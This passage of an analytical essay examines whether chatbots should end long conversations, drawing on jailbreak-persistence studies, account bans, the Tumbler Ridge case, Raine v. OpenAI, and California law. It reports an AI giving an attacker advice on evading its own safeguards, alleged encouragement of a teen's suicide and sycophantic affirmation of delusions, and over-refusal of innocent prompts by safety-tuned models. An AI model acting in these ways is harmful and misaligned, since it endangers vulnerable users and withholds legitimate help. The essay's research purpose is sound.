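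*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* reports that safe replies fell from nearly 100 percent to about 45 percent by the eleventh turn, which fits OpenAI's account. But the paper attributes the decline to sustained persistence and not to the number of turns alone, and its experiments don't isolate a cause. If a model had a constant 7 percent chance per turn of giving in, and kept complying once it had, about 45 percent of replies would also be safe at the eleventh turn, without the safeguards getting any weaker beforehand. But only about 80 percent would be safe by the third turn, which fits poorly with the near-perfect start.

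Experiments that vary length without a persistent attacker give mixed results. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) with up to 200,000 tokens of other text added to their context. At the same length, some models refused more often and others less. Models built to handle a million tokens or more lost over half their performance by 100,000 tokens, on both harmful and harmless tasks. A very long chat may therefore give an attacker worse help even if it makes the model more willing to comply.

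Replies can also get worse when nobody is attacking the model. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a language model played a child who asked five questions in a row. The answers often got worse over the five turns, even from models that did well on single questions. The decline was steepest in four open-weight models, three of them small. The experiment measured how well the answers suited children, so it supports only the general point that later replies can be worse than a good first one.

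Since its 2025 statement, OpenAI has reported that an updated GPT-5 is more than 95 percent reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further changes that improved safe responses in long simulated conversations by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If the 16 percent is a relative improvement, it could mean a rise from 50 to 58 percent or from 80 to 93 percent, and the second would leave far fewer unsafe responses for an attacker to exploit.

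The case for ending long chats is therefore strongest for a model that loses its safeguards as the context grows. If the developer fixed that problem, there would be much less reason to end long chats.

### What each measure takes away

Ending a chat is one of several ways to make persistence harder, and each of them removes something different:

| Measure | What the user loses | What the user can still do |
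|---|---|---|
| Ending the chat | The context built up in it | Start again with what he learnt from the refusals |
| Timeout | Time | Return after the wait, or use another service meanwhile |
| Account ban | The account and its history | Register again, if the provider doesn't recognise him |
| Linking conversations | The benefit of splitting up a task or starting afresh | Use an account that the provider can't link to the first |

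The context lost when a chat ends is also evidence of the user's intent. In the earlier example, the man's five requests for help getting into his former partner's email put the probability of hostile intent at 60 percent. If the system ends that chat and he opens another, the model sees only his latest message, which may look innocent. Ending the chat can therefore help him unless the provider carries the record of his refused requests into the new one.

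A timeout makes a user wait before starting another chat. A user who needs ten chats has to wait nine times, which takes an hour and a half with ten-minute timeouts and nine days with the 24-hour lockouts that Meta's app imposed in the McGill audit. Nine days would probably deter someone acting on impulse, but someone who has planned a crime for months might wait or try a different chatbot.

OpenAI combines several of these measures when users request child sexual abuse material. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, ChatGPT stops the conversation, shows a warning and hides the chat from the user's history, so the user can't reopen it. OpenAI may also suspend the account temporarily, and repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions or, after a separate review, permanent closure. Users can appeal, but an appeal doesn't automatically restore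 access.

This arrangement deals with the weakness in the 30-attempts calculation, because a violation in one chat affects the response to the next violation. But it applies only to personal accounts on the web and in the mobile apps, not to voice mode, the desktop apps or business workspaces. People who use ChatGPT without signing in may see a warning, but they have no account for OpenAI to suspend.

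### Linking one conversation to the next

For a few severe risks, OpenAI now carries some evidence from one chat to another. Its 2026 post describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If a user hints at violence in one conversation and asks a related practical question in the next, ChatGPT can interpret the question in light of the hint. The summaries fit well with ending chats, because the safety-relevant facts remain available after the user loses the context he built up.

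In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52 percent for harm to others and 39 percent for suicide and self-harm. The gain for harm to others was much larger than the 16 percent within a single long chat, perhaps because the model previously had little information from earlier chats. But the tests measured ChatGPT's replies in simulated conversations, so they don't show whether real users gave up.

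A mistaken summary could affect an innocent person's later chats. A novelist whose research the system had summarised as a plan might get guarded answers to unrelated questions without knowing why. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in user preference between replies with and without the summaries, which suggests that such errors are uncommon in ordinary chats, but we can't tell from this how often they affect people who discuss violence for legitimate reasons.

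The summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, although OpenAI says it may extend the method to biology and cybersecurity. In those fields, a user might split a technical task into harmless-looking pieces, and a model may not refuse even when it sees all the pieces together. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared harmful aims stated directly in the text with aims that a model had to infer from fragments. Two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with extra safety training refused all of the directly stated aims but were less reliable with the inferred ones. They also refused 41 and 36 percent of innocent test prompts, compared with 1.6 percent for the original model. Larger models may do better, but a provider that links conversations still has to make sure that its model acts on the combined information.

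### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account, human reviewers assessed it, and OpenAI banned it in June 2025 without referring it to the police.

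OpenAI already had a system for finding people who return after a ban, but the company discovered the attacker's second ChatGPT account only after her name became public. It then gave the details to the police. Detection and review had worked well enough to close one account, but closing it did not keep her off the service.

The victims' families dispute that she evaded a ban, because they say there was no real ban. Harrison Dupré reports their allegation in *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter*. They allege that OpenAI's customer service told people with deactivated accounts that they could register again, immediately if they used a different email address. The message quoted in the article refers to the "deletion" of an account, so OpenAI may have written it for people who had deleted their own, but the families say it went to people whom OpenAI had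 removed. OpenAI declined to comment to the magazine. If the allegation is true, the case is better evidence about whether OpenAI was trying to keep banned users out than about how hard it is to do so.

The case provides much weaker evidence about prevention. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the province, which is also suing, claims a referral could have stopped the attack. But CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that the authorities had already been in contact with the attacker several times and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. A warning from OpenAI might have persuaded them to act, or it might have added little to what they knew.

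It is also unclear whether a ban she couldn't get around would have changed the outcome. She could have used another chatbot, or carried out the attack without one. The case became known because the attack took place. If other bans led people to abandon similar plans, nobody would hear about them, so one failure can't show how often bans work.

OpenAI has since changed its referral rules. The company told CityNews (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026) that it avoided over-enforcement because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns. The revised criteria account for the fact that a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if the company discovered it today, and commits OpenAI to better detection of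 returning users, starting with the most dangerous.

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may reveal more. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that there were 41 by November 2026. OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games.

On 3 December, a federal judge in California rejected OpenAI's request to keep the attacker's chat logs sealed. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she allowed only narrow redactions, including advice on making weapons. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the complaints were due to be filed publicly, without the other redactions, on 8 December.

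The Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT logs could show whether the model's refusals held. The magazine Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. If so, continuing the conversation gave her help with evading the safeguards as well as another chance to ask. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation into its practices and its applications' interactions with her. OpenAI is challenging that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

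### What OpenAI discloses about people who come back

OpenAI publishes its rules for repeat offenders in some detail. Its *Transparency and content moderation* lists past and repeat violations among the factors the company considers when setting a penalty. But its 2026 post on community safety, which sets out its approach to bans, doesn't report how many banned users return, how quickly the company finds them, or how many people it mistakes for banned users.

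OpenAI's report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, including some behind scams and covert influence operations. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes one case, a group in Cambodia that had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and its own administration. After a tip from WhatsApp, OpenAI banned the group's accounts and made it harder for the group to open new ones.

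The number of disrupted networks measures OpenAI's activity, but to judge whether the bans worked, an outsider would also need to know how many of those networks were using ChatGPT again a month later. Bans may hinder these networks more than they hinder one person with a single question, because a group that uses ChatGPT for its daily work needs many accounts that last.

A banned user can also return without opening a second account, by appealing the ban. Providers need appeals because some bans are mistakes, but they can also restore the wrong account. In *Doe Declaration and Exhibits A G*, filed in a lawsuit against OpenAI, Doe (2026) says that a man who was harassing her continued to generate false psychological profiles of her after his account was restored. She also says that she reported him in November 2025 and that OpenAI evidently took no action. These claims come from only one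 party to the lawsuit.

Stricter enforcement can also shut out people who did nothing wrong. *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a user who said that OpenAI had banned him over a supposed link to a closed account and rejected his appeal about an hour later. Another complained that OpenAI had rejected his appeal in about a minute. Nobody outside the company can tell whether these bans were mistakes. But any method of linking accounts will sometimes mistake one person for another when they share a computer, a network or a payment card, and anyone wrongly banned loses their chat history as well as their access.

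### When people move elsewhere

A user who can't get back into one service may go to another, which matters most if the new service has weaker safeguards. Suppose that a hostile user who stays has a 45 percent chance of succeeding, and that a ban makes half of such users give up while the rest move to a service where they succeed 90 percent of the time. The ban leaves the overall success rate at 45 percent, and the provider can no longer monitor these users or warn the police about them.

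Some evidence of such movement comes from social media. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, cites a 2025 study by New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which found that heavier moderation of militancy-related content had led sympathisers to move to less regulated services such as Telegram. Chatbot users could be less likely to move than social media users, because people go to Telegram partly for the company of others who share their views, which a chatbot doesn't offer. They could also be more likely to move, because they can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where no provider can end the chat or ban them.

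Ending a conversation can still reduce harm when the user moves to another service. If that service's model is weaker, its help may be less dangerous even if it never refuses a request. Ending chats and banning accounts are therefore most useful when a service's model is much more capable than the alternatives, and least useful when the information is already easy to find.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

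Neither OpenAI's internal tests nor the Tumbler Ridge case shows how much misuse ending a chat prevents, because neither compares users whose chats ended with similar users whose chats continued. A provider could make that comparison with a randomised trial that assigned each user its detector flagged as probably hostile to one of three groups. In the first, the model would refuse and continue the chat. In the second, the system would end the chat but let the user start a new one. In the third, it would end the chat, impose a timeout and carry a summary into the user's next chat.

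The provider would have to randomise users rather than chats, since the question is what a person does after a chat ends. It would follow each user for perhaps 30 days across all the accounts it could link to him. The main outcome would be whether he got the harmful help he wanted through any of those accounts, as judged by reviewers who didn't know which group he was in. The provider should also count complaints and lost work among users who turned out to be innocent. It should exclude from the trial anyone who might be in danger or about to hurt someone, because these users need a different response.

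Such a trial would need thousands of hostile users. If 10 percent of those in the first group eventually succeeded, the provider would need about 3,200 users per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 8 percent. A service with hundreds of millions of users could probably find that many hostile ones, but a small service could not.

Displacement would bias the result in favour of ending conversations, because a user who moved to another company's chatbot, or to an account that the provider couldn't link, would look like someone who had given up. In a separate experiment, researchers could pay testers to pursue a harmless stand-in for a dangerous goal, such as extracting a secret phrase that the model is instructed to withhold, and let them restart or switch services freely. That would show what testers gain by restarting and whether they prefer to switch. It wouldn't show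 how many real users give up, because the testers are paid to persist.

A provider that already ends chats above a fixed risk score could get a rougher answer without randomising anyone, by comparing users who score just above the threshold with those who score just below it. The two groups should be similar, except that the system has ended the first group's chats. If a smaller share of that group obtained harmful help over the following month, ending their chats would be the most likely reason. The comparison would apply only to users near the threshold, whose intent is unclear, and the most determined attackers might behave differently.

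## People in crisis: when staying is deliberate and ending can do harm

A conversation can be dangerous without a hostile user. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts usually isn't trying to defeat its safeguards, and someone who comes to believe that the chatbot is conscious and has chosen them may be sincere throughout. The user is the one at risk, and part of the risk may come from the chatbot's own replies. The probability that the user is hostile, p in the earlier decision model, would be close to zero, so a system that ended conversations only when it suspected hostility would never end conversations like these.

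A chatbot may keep talking with someone in crisis because of poor detection or helpfulness pressure, or because its developer told it to stay in the conversation, as Anthropic does with Claude. A lawsuit against OpenAI is partly about whether a similar choice was a safeguard or a defect.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the complaint at length. The complaint alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, confided in it within months, and became dependent on it. It also alleges that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, encouraged his suicidal thinking and gave him practical information. In one exchange, Adam wrote that he wanted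 someone to find a sign of his plans and try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden.

The complaint calls GPT-4o sycophantic, but the update that made the model notorious for flattery was released two weeks after Adam's death, so that update can't have contributed to it.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. The number of flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had also recorded that Adam was 16 and that he called it his "primary lifeline".

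His parents say none of this made ChatGPT stop. In CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*, Maria Raine says that it knew he was suicidal and "just kept going". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI could have intervened. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the complaint says the company uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

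In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to focus on the guidelines that OpenAI writes for its models, now called the Model Spec. *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the plaintiffs' side, quotes three versions:

| Date | Guidance on self-harm, as the plaintiffs quote it |
|---|---|
| 2022 to May 2024 | Give a refusal, such as "I can't answer that" |
| 8 May 2024 | Do "not change or quit the conversation", and do "not encourage or enable self-harm" |
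| 12 February 2025 | Still don't quit, but "take care in risky situations" and "try to prevent imminent real-world harm" |

The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI removed safeguards twice, both times to increase engagement. They say the model's primary instruction was to stay in the conversation, and that this contradicted a secondary instruction not to encourage self-harm. The contradiction is doubtful, since crisis line volunteers keep people talking without encouraging them to hurt themselves. The plaintiffs' objection to the February wording is stronger, because Adam discussed suicide for months, and a model told to prevent imminent harm might conclude on almost any day that the harm wasn't imminent yet.

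By the plaintiffs' own account, the oldest guideline required ChatGPT to refuse, which would have left the conversation open. On this account, OpenAI later had ChatGPT engage instead of refusing, but the conversation stayed open either way. Under the older rule, Adam might have received far less harmful material, but he could still have kept sending messages.

OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. In its answer to the lawsuit, it says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death. It told CBS News that it has kept strengthening ChatGPT's responses in acute situations, with input from mental health experts.

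National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI in February 2026, and the order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine among the cases it covers. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield it from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that design choices that put emotional intimacy ahead of safety are product defects.

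### What the flags establish

If the complaint's figures are right, detection did not fail completely. It is hard to believe that all 377 of the classifier's flags over several months were mistakes, especially the 23 that scored above 90 percent. OpenAI's defence supports the same conclusion. If ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, it must have detected a problem on many of those occasions.

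Detection did fail in places. The complaint says the last image Adam uploaded, on the day he died, scored 0 percent for self-harm risk, although months of earlier messages made its meaning clear. A detector that scores each item alone can't take those earlier messages into account.

Judging by the plaintiffs' later figures, the flags may also have missed many messages. *News Alert* puts Adam's use in March at 200 chats a day, 11 percent of them with self-harm language. If "chats" means messages, that is about 22 a day, or nearly 700 in the month, more than the 377 flags in the whole record. Either the moderation system missed most of the messages with such language, or the two counts measure different things.

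The scores also don't measure danger directly, since a bereaved friend can write about self-harm too. Adam's conversations stood out for their combination of more flags each month, a known age, and photographs of injuries that, according to the complaint, the system recognised. A person who read all of that together would surely have been alarmed. The counts don't show whether any person or program at OpenAI did read it together.

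The reason for not acting therefore remains unclear. The moderation system may have recorded scores without being connected to the model's replies. OpenAI may have set the threshold for intervening too high, perhaps to avoid the false alarms a lower one would bring. Training for helpfulness may have kept the model answering, or the model may have followed a guideline to stay in the conversation. These explanations could all be true, and determining which ones apply would require internal records, such as those showing who or what received the flags, which responses were available, and why OpenAI changed its guidelines.

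The guideline could explain why ChatGPT stayed in the conversation, but it can't excuse the alleged encouragement. The May 2024 version prohibited such encouragement outright, and even the looser February 2025 version gave little support for it. The wording also doesn't show OpenAI's motive, since a company might tell a model not to quit a conversation either to increase engagement or because it had listened to crisis counsellors.

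### The argument for ending

James O'Donnell argued in MIT Technology Review in October 2025 that chatbots should be able to hang up on people. A chatbot never has to stop, so it can keep feeding a delusion or a suicidal plan for as long as the user keeps writing. If its replies are causing the harm, ending the conversation stops them, whereas adding a crisis message does not.

Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes how Stanford researchers studied the way such damage develops, using verbatim transcripts of 19 real conversations between people and chatbots. Typically, the user offered a grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea, and the chatbot affirmed it with affectionate reassurance and sometimes helped to build on it. Some users came to think they had found a uniquely conscious chatbot. The researchers saw relationships and careers ruined,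 and one participant died by suicide.

Jared Moore, the study's first author, blames miscalibration. Models tend to extend conversations and defer to the user, which makes them better assistants, but they have no way to slow a spiralling conversation or route an unstable person towards help. This resembles helpfulness pressure, except that the user isn't asking for anything forbidden. A model trained only to refuse harmful requests might not refuse anything in a long conversation about the user's cosmic importance.

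Nineteen transcripts can show how spirals unfold, but not how common they are or whether ending the chat would have stopped them. The researchers propose clear rules for escalating a crisis, tests of whether models tend to encourage delusions, and filters that flag warning signs, but they don't recommend ending chats. They acknowledge that privacy concerns could be an obstacle to the filters.

Some families now treat the failure to end a conversation as a wrong in itself. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, is one of the plaintiffs covered in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. According to The San Francisco Focal, Habib alleges in his lawsuit that when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Both allegations matter, because ending the conversation without alerting anyone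 would have left Mathias alone.

### The argument for staying

Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may have told nobody else. If the chatbot then ends the conversation, the person may feel rejected again and be less willing to confide in anyone afterwards. The provider also loses its only chance to suggest a helpline or notice that things are getting worse. The crisis service ThroughLine has warned about this danger. O'Donnell also accepts that an abrupt ending could hurt a user who has become dependent on a chatbot.

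Another argument for continuing the conversation is that a model can often repair the damage from a bad response, for example by withdrawing a careless reassurance or asking what the person meant.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, provide some evidence about what would need repair. They took 298 dialogues from an existing collection of ethically sensitive conversations and had a language model extract a profile of each user, including their emotional vocabulary, attitude to the assistant and underlying goal. Simulated users with these profiles then talked to popular chatbots over several turns. Their emotions moved through five equal scheduled stages, from mild confusion to blame, then direct challenges to the assistant, and finally weary detachment.

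The chatbots generally stayed polite and safe in tone, but struggled to combine empathy with ethical guidance. Some replies were shallow or repetitive, some moralised rigidly, and some softened a boundary to sound kind. Deng and colleagues sorted the failures into three categories with seven subtypes, and found that failures became more likely as the user's emotions escalated.

This partly supports the repair argument. If a chatbot goes wrong by being too agreeable or too preachy, the natural remedy is a better reply, and Deng and colleagues call for developers to calibrate empathy and responsibility together. But their main finding also supports the opposing argument, because the chatbots did worst late in the conversation, when the user was most upset and a real person would most need them to repair an earlier mistake.

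The simulated users also weren't people in crisis. Many were rationalising bad behaviour or testing the assistant's morals, and Deng and colleagues say they didn't aim to replicate real users exactly. Neither their study nor Stanford's made the comparison that would settle the argument, between what happens to people after a chatbot stays in a conversation and what happens after it ends it.

### When the chatbot itself is the risk

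The two arguments rest on different assumptions about how the chatbot will behave, and the earlier decision model can make this explicit if its terms change. Let m be the probability that the chatbot will do the user serious harm if it stays, and H the size of that harm. Let B be the benefit of its staying if it does no such harm, and A the harm of cutting the user off. On average, staying is worth (1 − m)B − mH and ending is worth −A. Ending is better when

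m > (A + B) / (H + B).

With A = 2, B = 1 and H = 10, the threshold is 3/11, or about 27 percent. These numbers are invented. H should arguably be far larger when a life is at stake, which would lower the threshold. But if a developer thinks abandonment is nearly as dangerous as a bad reply, A should also be larger, which would raise the threshold again.

This formula doesn't include the probability that the user is hostile. Better detection of distress isn't enough to decide whether to end the conversation, because it shows that someone needs help but not whether this chatbot is likely to provide it. A developer has to estimate m by testing its own model.

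Gemini's failure rate on self-harm in the McGill audit was 83 percent before the model change and 33 percent after it, both above the illustrative threshold. But the simulated users were seeking harmful content, so most people in distress would presumably encounter it less often.

A developer that tells its model to stay therefore relies on m being low. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations, and Adam's conversations went on for months. If the complaint is accurate, m was very high by the end, and the instruction to stay was dangerous, though it might have been sound for a reliable model.

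### Between staying and leaving

A system doesn't have to choose between carrying on unchanged and closing the chat. It has at least four intermediate responses:

| Response | What stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Closing one topic | Any help with methods or plans | The user may get round the refusal or feel rejected |
| Offering a human contact | Nothing | The user may ignore it while harmful replies continue |
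| Suggesting a break | Nothing, unless the user agrees | A person in acute danger may be alone during the break |
| Ending with a handover | The chat | The user is left alone if the handover fails |

A model can close one topic by refusing to discuss methods while still talking with the person about what happened today, who is nearby and whom they could call. This reduces m without the harm of cutting anyone off. OpenAI now describes roughly this approach, saying, according to CBS News, that it has trained ChatGPT to de-escalate, refuse details and redirect the user to safer alternatives. The approach fails if the model stops refusing, whether the user is desperate or hostile. It also does little for a delusion, which has no single topic to close.

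Offering a human contact barely inconveniences a user who doesn't need it, so a system can do so on weak evidence. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals, if correct, shows the limit of this approach. If someone has ignored a referral 50 times, repeating it in the same form probably won't work. A link is also a weak kind of contact. A button that places the call, or a counsellor who joins the chat, requires much less effort from a person who is struggling to act.

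A break seems better suited to a delusional spiral than to an acute crisis. A spiral builds through hours of reinforcement, and a night's sleep or a conversation with a friend may interrupt it. Someone who is about to hurt themselves needs company, so suggesting that they step away from the screen could be the wrong advice.

Ending with a handover depends on how many people accept the handover. Suppose that a user who reaches a counsellor gains 3, while one who doesn't loses 2 from being cut off, as before. If a fraction t of users get through, then

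A = 2(1 − t) − 3t = 2 − 5t.

If 20 percent get through, A falls to 1 and the threshold for ending falls from 27 to 18 percent. At 60 percent, the threshold reaches zero, so ending with a handover is at least as good as staying, even if the chatbot never does harm. However, the chatbot could make the same offer and stay with the user until the counsellor answered. Closing the chat before then makes sense only if the chatbot's replies are dangerous, or if people are more likely to accept human help once the chatbot is no longer available.

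These arguments suggest that in most crises a model should stop discussing the dangerous topic at once, offer early and easy contact with a human helper, and end the chat only after the helper has arrived or when the model can't be trusted to continue. This sequence has not been tested.

### What the law requires

California has a law in force on this subject, Senate Bill 243, which doesn't require a chatbot to end a conversation. The law applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. The definition names no products, and a general assistant could arguably fall within it.

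This law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review. An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless it has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

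From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they have issued. The public will know more than it does now, but a rising count could mean better detection, more false alarms or more people in distress. The count also won't show whether anyone called.

A second California law goes further for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119 on 10 September 2026, and lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. Operators that admit children must provide a timely and clear referral to a crisis service, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). If the operator determines there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account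 is linked to the child's (unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm), give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with a helpline, or both.

The Raines' side attacked the word "imminent" in OpenAI's guidelines. In Adam's Law, it limits only the stronger measures, not the basic referral. But an operator that interpreted the word narrowly could still refer a child to a helpline for months without telling a parent.

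Adam's Law does impose one kind of ending, an automatic cut-off based on time, whatever the child is talking about. By default, a child may spend no more than one hour in a continuous session and two hours a day with an operator's companion chatbots, and only a parent can change those limits. The limits would have applied to Adam, who was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025, according to the complaint. The cut-off could also close a chat in the middle of a crisis, because the section makes no exception for one, so operators will have to design the handover for that moment themselves.

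The new act removes the older law's three-hour break reminder for minors. California acts normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, but the new time limits start six months later, so minors may be covered by neither rule in the first half of 2027.

Courts could add further duties. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, accusing it of various illegal activities (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI told a federal court in November that it shouldn't be held to the standard that requires psychotherapists to warn the authorities about a patient's credible violent threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). That argument concerns threats to other people, but it fits poorly with a policy of staying in crisis conversations, because the best reason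 for staying is that a counsellor would, and a counsellor who stays also has a duty to act on what the patient discloses.
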